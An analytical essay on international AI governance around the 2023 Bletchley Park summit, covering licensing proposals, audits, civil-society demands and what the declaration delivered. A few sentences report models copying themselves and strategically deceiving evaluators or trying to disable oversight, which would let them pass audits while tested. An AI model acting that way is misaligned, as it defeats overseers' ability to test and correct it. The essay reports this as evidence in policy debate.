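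Certifying countries also answered an objection about secrecy. Governments with leading AI companies would not want foreign inspectors to see how those companies built their models, and under this plan each government would use its own inspectors. Smaller countries could ask the international body to inspect companies for them. The plan's weak point is that it needs the great powers to agree. They share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the paper conceded that their interests in AI regulation diverge. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, argued that a few major countries could start and use access to their markets to attract others. It did not cover military AI.

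Other researchers considered stricter forms of oversight. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described options ranging from countries reporting on their own compliance, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. Two years later, stricter oversight was still only a proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviewed the certification plan as one option among several, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new agency would check compliance remotely using cryptography and might eventually send auditors into data centres.

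### An invented developer, from planning to withdrawal

Imagine a company called Larkfield in a country that has adopted the whole roadmap. It plans to train a model on 20,000 chips for 150 days, or about 13 million seconds. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is

20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (1.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

The September submission contains no number to compare this with, but the institute used a threshold of 10²⁶ in a policy it published seven weeks later. Under that threshold, Larkfield needs a licence. It would not need one if it trained for 140 days instead, so the regulator would have to watch for companies that stop just below the threshold.

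Before training, Larkfield reports the planned run to the national AI agency and applies for a licence. It has to show that it can protect the weights from theft and that it has tested smaller versions of the model. One of these versions was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so the agency grants the licence on condition that Larkfield tests for this ability throughout the run.

Halfway through training, the model writes working attacks on old but widely used software. Larkfield pauses, changes the training data and reports what it has found. It could have settled for a smaller model instead.

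Before release, an independent auditor tests the finished model for several weeks. If the model failed, Larkfield could not release it. The model passes, but the auditor finds that some uses would be dangerous, so Larkfield can offer it only through its own servers, to customers whose identity it has checked, and cannot publish the weights.

*After release.* Four months later, customers connect the model to a new tool, and the combination can break into company networks with little human help. Larkfield records the incidents in the global database that the institute proposed, and repeats the risk assessment. The assessed risk is now high enough that the agency orders Larkfield to withdraw the model, and the company cuts off access the same day. Customers lose a service that some had come to rely on. *Frontier AI Regulation* advises against uses in which sudden withdrawal would be dangerous.

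Companies whose networks were attacked sue Larkfield under the revised liability law. If a thief had copied the weights before the withdrawal, the order would not have affected the copy.

The roadmap leaves out details that would matter a great deal to a real company like Larkfield, such as how long the agency may take to decide on a licence and whether the company can appeal.

### The Scorecard and the Safety Standards Policy

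The Future of Life Institute returned to these ideas in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), dated 30 October, two days before the summit opened, and last revised on 6 November, after the summit. It appeared far too late to influence the drafting of the declaration, but it shows how the institute judged its rivals and gives the numbers missing from the September submission.

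The Scorecard compares seventeen proposals on twelve yes-or-no criteria. Six concern the content of the rules: whether a proposal includes safety requirements, registration, independent audits, a duty on developers to demonstrate safety, numerical limits on risk, and liability. The other six are whether it limits computing power, whether it avoids exemptions for open-source models, for large language models and for military AI, whether it calls for an international regulator, and whether it avoids advocating the replacement of humanity by machines. The institute did not total the results, so the order below is based on a count of the ticks.

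| Criteria met (of 12) | Proposals |
|---|---|
| 12 | Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development |
| 11 | The institute's own policy; PauseAI's proposal; a draft Treaty on AI Safety and Collaboration |
| 10 | Ditchley Declaration |
| 9 | The International AI Organization of Trager and colleagues; "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" |
| 8 | EU AI Act compromise text; AI Treaty open letter |
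| 7 | Chinese AI policy |
| 6 | President Biden's executive order; French proposal to revise the AI Act |
| 5 | British government's "Emerging Processes" for frontier AI safety; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 4 | Partnership on AI's deployment guidance |
| 1 | Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| 0 | Richard Sutton's "AI Succession" |

The institute concluded that there was a consensus on the necessary safety requirements and that its own policy largely reflected it, but its method is too weak to support this. The institute chose the proposals and the criteria, judged its own entry, and gave no reasons for individual verdicts. Campaign proposals also score higher than laws because they haven't yet had to be compromised to pass a parliament. At least one verdict looks wrong. The plan for an International AI Organization gets a tick for not exempting military AI, although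 it covers only civilian AI. The table is more useful as a guide to what the institute wanted. It also clearly shows how far the host government's own document was from that, since the document contained safety measures but no registration, audit requirement or liability.

The Safety Standards Policy took its idea of four AI Safety Levels from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and attached legal requirements to them. Either a model's abilities or the amount of computation can put it in a higher level.

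| Level | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible risk, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, not yet reliable enough to be useful | Registration with the national authority | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| 3 | 10²⁶ operations, or a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or limited autonomy | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an estimate that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
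| 4 | 10²⁷ operations, or potential to lead to artificial general intelligence | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its specifications |

The policy defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a human expert. It would also make developers above level 1 liable for any harm their models contribute to, including harm done with stolen weights.

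These terms were much tougher than those of September, when the institute had referred governments to a plan in which the international body certified countries and never approved a company's model. The institute now wanted an agency, possibly modelled on the IAEA, to approve the largest models one by one. Until that agency existed, level 4 systems would need approval from the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto them. The proof required would include a model's "alignment with human values", but Anderljung and colleagues had described reliable control of powerful models as a largely unsolved technical problem, so the level 4 rules amounted to a ban for the time being. The institute also called for an immediate pause on all systems that did not meet the standards, while insisting that society could go on enjoying commercial AI of the kind already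 in use.

The institute differed most sharply from Anthropic on this point. Both policies require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, but the institute complained that Anthropic's policy lets development continue as long as the company itself considers it safe.

### Would licences protect the leading companies?

A large company can pay for auditors, lawyers and security staff more easily than a new competitor can, and a regulator that relies on the industry for expertise may come to share its views. Anderljung and colleagues listed both dangers among the uncertainties of their proposal. Critics could also point out that staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, although it stated that this did not imply their employers' endorsement.

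Supporters of licensing answer that a high threshold leaves small companies alone and that governments can subsidise newcomers and enforce competition law. This is fairly convincing at 10²⁶ operations, because a company that can afford that much computing power can afford an audit. It is less convincing at 10²⁴, the example Trager and colleagues gave, which is a hundred times lower. The argument also weakens over time, because a fixed threshold will affect smaller companies as chips become cheaper, and lowering it to keep up with better algorithms will affect still more of them.

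The institute also argued that competition makes voluntary rules insufficient. Its later index of AI companies' safety practices offers some evidence on this. In December 2025, Max Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously in the absence of government standards. Four of the five American companies now answered its survey, and he cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement. But in the July 2026 edition, existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, and four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, but the institute runs the index and campaigns for binding rules. Low grades suggest that public pressure has not been enough to make companies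 meet the reviewers' standards. They do not show that licensing would work better, or how much it would reduce competition.

### The dispute over open models

Open release makes advanced AI cheaper to use and lets academics study models they could not afford to train. It also helps outsiders hold developers to account. Anderljung and colleagues accepted these benefits and called open release potentially "an important public good". They argued only that the most capable models might need tighter control, and compared this to how security researchers keep a newly found software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it.

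Their examples of how models spread can support either side. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600, though later work suggested that such imitations do not match the original. The case shows how quickly weights can spread and how cheaply people can adapt them. But Meta had not released LLaMA openly, so a ban on open release would not have prevented the leak, though better security might have. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, illustrates the benefits that restrictions could prevent. Two years after DeepMind announced it, an outside group published an open equivalent, which gave biologists a version that ran faster and had needed much less training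 data.

The institute's draft declaration would restrict open release only above a capability threshold, which should leave most research untouched. Its effect would depend on where governments set the threshold and how well anyone can measure whether a model has crossed it. Shevlane and colleagues listed a model's ability to copy itself and spread as a dangerous capability in 2023. By 2025, researchers had reported it in 11 of 32 systems they tested, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated auditing. A regulator might already have to forbid the open release of many models if it accepted such results, but might forbid none if it doubted that the tests reflected real conditions.

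### Could auditors do the job?

In 2023, even proponents of audits thought the methods were immature. Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside auditors "under-developed", and Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that were more standardised, more objective and better at showing whether a model had a dangerous ability. A compulsory audit based on poor tests could approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and its official status would make either result look more reliable than it was.

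The Safety Standards Policy deals with this by placing the burden of proof on developers, as drug regulators do. If nobody can yet show that a model is safe, the developer has to wait. This is consistent, but it amounts to a ban until the science improves, whereas drug companies already have an established way to meet the burden through clinical trials.

Tests have since come to cover a wider range of capabilities. In 2024, researchers tested Google's Gemini models for persuasion, cyberattack skills, self-proliferation, reasoning about themselves and help with weapons of mass destruction. But *ANCHOR* criticises this and similar work for testing isolated capabilities in scenarios that researchers designed. It also cites experiments from 2025 in which advanced models strategically deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight. Such deception is a harder problem than a shortage of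 auditors, because if a model can recognise and mislead its examiners, an audit may measure only how it behaves when tested. This strengthens the institute's case for monitoring models after release, but makes its reliance on a pass-or-fail result beforehand harder to justify.

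## What unions, rights groups, scientists and citizens asked of the same summit

The Future of Life Institute wrote to the British hosts seven weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The other main requests came much later. Two dozen scientists published theirs on 24 October 2023, and more than 100 unions, rights groups and individuals signed an open letter on 30 October. Twelve civil-society participants issued a communique on the summit's first day, and a panel of citizens reported the day after it closed. By 30 October officials had fixed the summit's scope and probably most of its declaration, so the late requests could change little there. But some concerned laws and institutions that governments had yet to create.

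### The open letter of 30 October

Three organisations coordinated the letter to Rishi Sunak: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say in data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. The TUC's list of signatories included the main American union federation (the AFL-CIO), the European and international union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and members of the House of Lords. Some signatories had links to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, or to the AI Council, which had advised the government.

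The coordinators' press release gives the total as more than 100 civil-society organisations in one place, and as more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners combined in another. The second count is probably right, because Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, later wrote in the Deccan Herald (2026) of over 100 "signatories".

The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They thought it focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks, and they objected that the companies building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for them. Their examples of present harm included workers fired by algorithm, loan applicants profiled unfairly by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit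 it). They also accused a handful of large companies of squeezing out small businesses and artists.

The letter's signatories asked for the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. The letter contains no request for a particular law, regulator or test. This probably made it easier for such different organisations to sign, but it also left the government free to claim it had responded by inviting a few more people next time.

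The coordinators were blunter in their own statements. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that AI already influenced who was hired and fired, while unions had no proper representation at the summit. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke accused British public bodies of using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale", but gave no figures. An academic quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* supported part of her charge, saying government already used AI in welfare benefits, social housing and migration, often with little transparency or risk assessment.

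### The communique from inside the summit

Seven organisations and five individuals who attended the summit signed the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and AI affect society. The other six organisations were the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals included the computer scientist Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. The AI Now Institute had also signed the open letter, so at least one of the summit's critics attended it.

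The communique covers much the same harms as the letter. Its examples include software that manages workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions about benefits, biometric systems in migration and schools, and image analysis that influences medical diagnoses. But the participants were far more specific about remedies. They wanted governments to begin by enforcing the laws that already applied to AI, and then to add laws that would:

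- require independent testing at every stage of development and use;
- give people redress, and make someone legally liable, when a system causes harm;
- let regulators impose sanctions.

They rejected voluntary measures as a substitute. They also argued that safety rules had enabled innovation in cars, aerospace and the life sciences.

The signatories also recommended that researchers at any safety institutes that came out of the summit study AI where people use it as well as in laboratories, and ask whether AI is the right tool for the task at all. They wanted this research to be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of their own access to companies' systems. They also said that governments should not use the need for more research as a reason to delay protections that the evidence already justified, such as compulsory transparency and testing.

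The signatories wrote that companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative, had used nearly the same phrase shortly before the summit. It is a common British idiom, so the similarity does not show that either side influenced the other.

Schaake also chaired one of the eight roundtables on 1 November, on the risks of integrating frontier AI into society. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), closely resembles the communique. It calls for clearer application of existing rules, tests that account for how people use a system, and citizens on government advisory boards. It also calls known risks of frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", applying "existential", the other camp's most alarming word, to harms the critics considered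 familiar.

The resemblance isn't surprising, since a signatory was in the chair. It shows that critics got their views into the official record, but the government published the summaries as chair of the summit and said that they were not government policy. Tennison went further in 2026, writing in the Deccan Herald that the few civil-society participants had visibly influenced the chair's separate summary of the whole summit. She didn't coordinate any of the official texts, so this is an informed outsider's judgement. She also thought that Bletchley Park had, in retrospect, come closer than any later summit to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies, although her organisation had earlier called it a missed opportunity.

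The participants agreed with much of the TUC's complaint about access. They described their views as those of "a limited few" and asked for more voices from outside the richer countries. All the participants were based in Britain or the United States, and none was a union.

### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also tried to show how the public might take part. It convened eleven members of the public to follow the summit and the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events that aimed to include communities with little say in earlier discussions of AI. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, says the members came from across England, and Tennison calls them representative, but neither explains how Connected by Data selected them.

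A group of eleven can't reflect a population closely, even if the organisers choose it by a perfect lottery. If one person in ten holds some view, there is about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that none of the eleven holds it. The Panel is better evidence of what people conclude after several days with experts than of what the English public thinks.

The members attended Fringe events, talked to experts, compared their own experiences and followed the news from Bletchley Park. On 3 November they presented seven recommendations:

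1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with poorer countries taking part;
2. a British system in which experts, civil society and industry supply evidence, and citizens work with the government on decisions;
3. efforts to teach people about AI's risks and opportunities at school, at home and at work;
4. training for people whose jobs change, possibly from a fund to which employers contribute;
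5. a continuing national conversation, with the Panel kept in being;
6. a shared vision of AI that serves human needs;
7. transparency from everyone involved.

The members supported the fifth by comparing themselves to jurors, whom the state already trusts with decisions that change lives. They suggested, under the seventh, something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models. It would protect a company's trade secrets in normal times, but investigators and the public could see the record after a failure. This was the Panel's most distinctive idea, so it would be the easiest to recognise if a government later adopted it.

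The members also reviewed the summit. They were glad that governments had acknowledged the importance of AI safety, and liked the comparisons with nuclear power and airlines. They wanted more about climate change, the power of technologists and current harms, especially through social media. They also wanted more about "practical safety systems" to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

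There is little sign that the government answered. Davies reports responses from Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google and the trade association techUK, whose deputy head warmly praised the Panel, but he names no minister or official. His bulletin came out on the day of the presentation, so it could not record a later reply. Participants at the official roundtables had called for citizens' involvement two days before the presentation, so they cannot have taken the idea from the Panel's report. A later research project, Public Voices in AI, worked with the Panel as an example of meaningful public inclusion, according to UKAIRS, a British symposium on AI research.

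### A third of research budgets for safety

The scientists addressed companies and public funders as well as governments. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* of large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of control. Their co-authors included three academics from Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute had proposed, along with Bengio, as a summit speaker. The paper appeared eight days before the summit (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023).

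Scientists asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They also called for national and international bodies to enforce standards. The University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *Sheila McIlraith co-authors consensus paper on AI risks and governance* summarises both requests.

In May 2024 the journal Science published a revised version by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It justifies the figure by arguing that spending on safety should be comparable to spending on making AI more capable. It estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Publication counts are a poor measure of spending, particularly when companies keep much of their research private, but a gap that large probably reflects a real imbalance.

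The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety research. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a company could get much closer to one third by relabelling such work as safety research. Bengio and colleagues listed research areas that should qualify, including examining a model's inner workings and reducing bias, but they did not propose who should check the accounts.

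The revised version also gives detailed advice on regulation. Developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Outside auditors would have on-site access from the start of a model's development. Requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed, so governments would not need to agree beforehand on how fast AI would advance. Governments would need to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Much of this resembles the Future of Life Institute's programme, but the revised version came out six months after the summit, so its wording is not evidence of what the scientists asked the British hosts to do.

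### Present harms or future catastrophe?

The critics' best argument was that AI's existing harms were far better documented than catastrophes that had not happened. The participants at Bletchley Park cited a decade of research on discrimination, breaches of privacy and security, weak competition and misinformation. To people who had watched governments ignore these harms, a summit about hypothetical ones looked like a way to avoid regulating.

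Bengio and colleagues replied, in effect, that waiting for a similar record would be reckless when some of the harm might be irreversible. They based their warning on problems researchers had already observed. The signals used to train AI systems rarely capture exactly what developers want, so a system can learn to satisfy the signal instead of doing what they intended. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. These problems are good reasons to expect some failures, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

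The government's summary of the roundtable on loss of control supports both sides. Participants agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that substantially evade human control. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. Whether that justifies strict rules depends on who has the burden of proof. Campaigners against catastrophic risk wanted developers to show that their systems were safe, whereas many of the critics wanted governments to deal first with harms that were already happening.

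To show urgency, the critics could point to people who were already losing jobs or benefits, while the scientists pointed to the speed of progress. In their revised paper, the scientists estimated that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. They argued that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, and compared AI with climate change, which governments had taken decades to confront. Their argument is convincing if preparing early does little harm, but the critics thought it was already drawing political attention away from their concerns.

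The hosts gave four of the eight roundtables on 1 November to particular risks. Three of these dealt with misuse, sudden advances in capability and loss of control. Schaake's was the only one on wider social effects, and its subject was frontier AI, so a simple algorithm that wrongly denied someone a benefit was strictly outside its scope.

But the summit's narrow focus does not prove that it led ministers to neglect present harms. To show this, the critics would have needed an example of a law or investigation that the government had dropped or delayed to concentrate on frontier AI, and neither the letter nor the communique contains one. The government held that other international processes would handle other risks, and *After the Summit* (2023) notes that the government welcomed such efforts in the declaration it signed. This answers the critics only to the extent that those processes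 work.

The participants also feared that treating a small part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would give the largest companies more power and produce unsuitable rules. The Future of Life Institute shared some of this concern and had asked the hosts to balance companies' views with those of independent experts.

Each side also claimed that its programme would help with the other's problem. The open letter's signatories expected action on present harms to lay the foundations for managing future ones. The scientists wrote that the choice was "not a question of either/or", because present and emerging risks often have similar causes and solutions. Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI, who chaired the roundtable on national policy, likewise reported that participants clearly recognised that governments should avoid a binary choice. This was easy to agree on at a summit because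 nobody there had to decide which bills would get parliamentary time.

### Testing the argument on Robodebt

The Future of Life Institute had addressed present harms by proposing a session on Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which it described as cases in which "simple algorithms" had disrupted societies. But its other proposals would have done little for the victims. Licences for large training runs and monitoring of computing power would not have applied, because Robodebt did not need a large data centre. An audit for dangerous capabilities would have found none. Changes to liability law might have helped, but the institute wanted them mainly to deter company leaders, and both scandals involved public authorities.

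The communique does better in the opposite case, that of Larkfield, the invented developer whose model learned to break into company networks. Under the communique, Larkfield would have faced independent tests before and after release. Regulators could have punished it for breaking the rules, and people harmed by the model could have sued. But Larkfield would not have needed permission to train the model, and the communique sets no level of ability at which it would have had to stop. Studying a system in use also comes too late if thieves copy the model before release.

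The two camps also shared people and sources. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which signed the communique, was one of the twelve experts the Future of Life Institute recommended to the hosts. The Future of Life Institute's section on safety standards and enforcement linked to the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on AI liability in Europe. Both camps wanted binding law and independent scrutiny, but they disagreed about which systems the law should cover first and who should help write it.

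| Request | Future of Life Institute | Open letter and communique | People's Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Yes, mainly for the most advanced models | Yes, for AI in general (communique only) | A British system of governance, with no specific laws |
| Independent scrutiny | Audits of potentially dangerous models before release | Tests at every stage, including real use (communique only) | A "flight recorder" for models |
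| Legal liability | Yes | Yes (communique only) | No request |
| Licences for large training runs | Yes | No request | No request |
| New global body | Yes, to coordinate governance and safety standards | No request | Yes, with citizens taking part |
| Balance to companies' influence | Independent academics and civil society | Affected communities and workers, with an equal seat | Citizens who share in decisions |
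| Priority | Preventing catastrophe | Harms that already affect people | Both |

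## What Bletchley Park and Seoul delivered, November 2023 to May 2024

Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Britain had circulated a draft of the summit declaration dated 16 October 2023, and that officials aimed to settle the final wording by 25 October. The Future of Life Institute's submission came five weeks before the draft. The scientists' paper came out on 24 October, a day before the target date, and the open letter from unions and rights groups on 30 October, five days after it.

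### From the October draft to the declaration

Governments softened several phrases between the draft and the final text. In October they warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". In the declaration they wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which few lay readers would recognise as the same warning. "Dangerous" capabilities became "harmful" or "significant" ones, and "clear" evaluation metrics became "appropriate" ones. The warning of catastrophic harm stayed almost unchanged. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had to accept the text, so some softening was likely no matter who proposed the original wording.

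Campaigners were not the only possible source of the language about loss of control. The European Commission, which took part in the negotiations, wanted any agreement to fit its own AI legislation and to address cyberattacks and advanced systems escaping control.

The final text is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which can be compared with the fifteen points of the institute's draft.

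| The institute's draft | The Bletchley Declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI could have catastrophic consequences through accidents, misuse or structural problems | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Agreed |
| No country can contain the risks alone | Many risks are "inherently international in nature" | Agreed |
| The public sector must lead, with careful regulation | Countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach | Weaker |
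| Meet in six months, and every six months after that | Meet again in 2024 | Weaker |
| More public money for safety research | Support for an international research network, with no promise of new money | Weaker |
| National AI safety strategies | "Risk-based policies" that may differ between countries | Weaker |
| Standards, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Evaluation metrics and testing tools, with no thresholds | Weaker |
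| Compulsory independent audits before release | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | Weaker |
| Protocols to stop anyone developing, deploying or stealing dangerous systems | Encouragement to be open about plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities | Weaker |
| Companies share information with the British Taskforce | More transparency from developers, with no mention of the Taskforce | Weaker |
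| Monitoring of large concentrations of computing power | Nothing | Absent |
| Limits on open release above a capability threshold | Nothing | Absent |
| Better cybersecurity at leading AI companies | Cybersecurity appears only as an area of risk | Absent |
| Changes to liability law | Nothing | Absent |
| A working group to design a global agency | Cooperation through existing forums and future summits | Absent |

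Governments accepted two points, weakened eight and left out five. Some of these classifications are debatable. A stricter reader could count audits as left out, because governments let developers do the testing and did not require independent checks.

The two points that governments accepted are the least distinctive. The extinction statement had called for global action on extreme risk in May, and the British draft already contained the word "catastrophic". The institute's more unusual category of "structural problems" did not appear. The points left out would have required more of governments, since most involved monitoring or restricting companies by law.

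Critics who wanted attention to present harms also won acknowledgement but little action. Governments listed housing, employment and justice among the areas where AI already posed significant risks, and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing bias, privacy and accountability. But their agenda for further work covered only frontier AI, and they left the other issues to existing forums. *After the Summit*, a paper by Southampton academics, considered it reasonable to argue that these issues should have been part of the summit's core focus.

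Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the declaration, but considered this unsurprising for a first compromise between rivals with different legal systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, called the declaration an important step forward because it showed international consensus that frontier AI carried significant risks. He works on advanced AI governance at Cambridge, so he may have been readier than most to value that consensus. The two judgements use different baselines. The declaration contains very little compared with the institute's draft, but before November 2023 the United States and China had no joint text on frontier risk.

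### Ideas that governments discussed but did not adopt

Some of the missing proposals did come up at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants agreed to discuss again in South Korea and France. Several resemble the campaigners' demands:

- putting the companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course";
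- presuming that models are dangerous until developers prove them safe, perhaps only above certain capability thresholds;
- testing models early in training, and trying to forecast their abilities before training starts;
- setting limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its users;
- requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

The other three concerned open models, interference in elections, and fair access to AI's benefits and protection from its harms.

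Participants in the roundtable on loss of control went further. According to the UK government's summary, they considered "greater restrictions upon, or potentially even a pause in", some frontier development, and thought this might be suitable in the near term if governments could stop bad actors from evading it. A pause, the Future of Life Institute's best-known demand, had therefore entered an official record within eight months of the open letter, but the summary does not name anyone who supported it.

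The roundtables also covered open models, cybersecurity and liability. One group raised the problem of withdrawing openly released models but wanted further discussion of the benefits. The group on company policies called better cybersecurity "a foundational measure" for all frontier developers. Licensing was on the programme of the national policy roundtable but does not appear in its summary. The Asia Business Daily's *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?* had reported in August that monitoring the buyers of AI chips was said to be on the agenda, but neither the declaration nor any roundtable summary mentions such monitoring.

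South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, supported a global agency, using a keynote speech to call for an international AI organisation under the United Nations (The Korea Times, 2023). The roundtable on international action instead set three priorities for the next twelve months, all in existing forums: understanding frontier AI, coordinating research and testing, and sharing the benefits.

These summaries show that governments knew about the stronger proposals and did not adopt them, but they are poor evidence of who raised those proposals. The Future of Life Institute attended, and its recommendations for Paris describe it as a "key civil society participant" (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Two days before the summit opened, its Safety Standards Policy had put the burden of proof on developers. But scientists in another roundtable also thought the burden should fall on developers.

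### The institute, the testing plan and the scientific report

Governments achieved more outside the declaration. Rishi Sunak announced the British AI Safety Institute on 26 October, in a speech previewing the summit. The institute would monitor AI development and risks and share its findings worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). The United States announced its own institute on 1 November, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety ‘Bletchley Declaration’* (2023).

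The British institute grew out of the Taskforce, which had begun to work on safety months before the Future of Life Institute wrote to the hosts. The plan to share the Taskforce's work internationally was Britain's, since the submission proposed that governments "welcome the UK's intention" to do so. The Future of Life Institute's own request was for national agencies with the power to enforce standards, and possibly an international research centre. Neither the British nor the American safety institute could forbid a release. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

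The testing plan came out of a smaller session on 2 November. Ten countries and the European Union took part, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not. The British government described the result more strongly each time it wrote about it:

| Text | What governments and companies had agreed |
|---|---|
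| Statement of the session, 2 November | Governments recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test models before and after release |
| Chair's summary, 2 November | "State-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released" |
| Statement to Parliament, 9 November | "A joint agreement" for testing before and after release |

The session statement in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the text closest to what participants accepted. It mostly records responsibilities and plans, with no deadline, no list of compulsory tests and no penalty for a company that refuses. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) therefore gives a somewhat flattering account of the plan.

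Campaigners asked for outside scrutiny before ministers did, in the pause letter of March 2023. But the testing plan derives more directly from the early access to models that three companies promised Sunak in June. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute asked for early access to be compulsory. At Bletchley Park, governments extended the voluntary arrangement to more companies but did not make it compulsory.

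The scientific report's history goes back to 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, reported that experts at a summer 2023 workshop run by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, suggested that new international institutions could develop "expert consensus". By mid-October Britain was proposing an annual "state of the science" report by academics whom the participating countries would nominate. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), Sunak said that he had proposed the panel and that the IPCC had inspired it.

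All the countries at the summit, including China, welcomed the report, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The Future of Life Institute had suggested him as a speaker, but he was already advising the Taskforce, and the institute did not request such a report in its submission. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the final one in January 2025. The report was probably easier to agree on than audits or licences because it would summarise existing research and bind nobody.

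### Did the Future of Life Institute secure a summit in May 2024?

The Future of Life Institute suggested May 2024 for a second summit, and governments met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The request came before the decision. In mid-October 2023 a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that Britain was aiming for follow-up meetings every six months. But about a week before the Bletchley summit, Michelle Donelan was still publicly undecided between yearly and six-monthly meetings, according to City AM's *AI summit could happen twice a year*. On 1 November she announced that South Korea would host a summit in six months and France another in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023).

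The matching month is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who proposed a second meeting six months after 1 November 2023 would have arrived at May 2024. The six-month interval is a better test. It was somewhat distinctive, since the experts at GovAI's workshop had suggested annual summits. But six months is a common interval for official meetings, and a government that wanted to keep up with new models could easily have chosen it unprompted.

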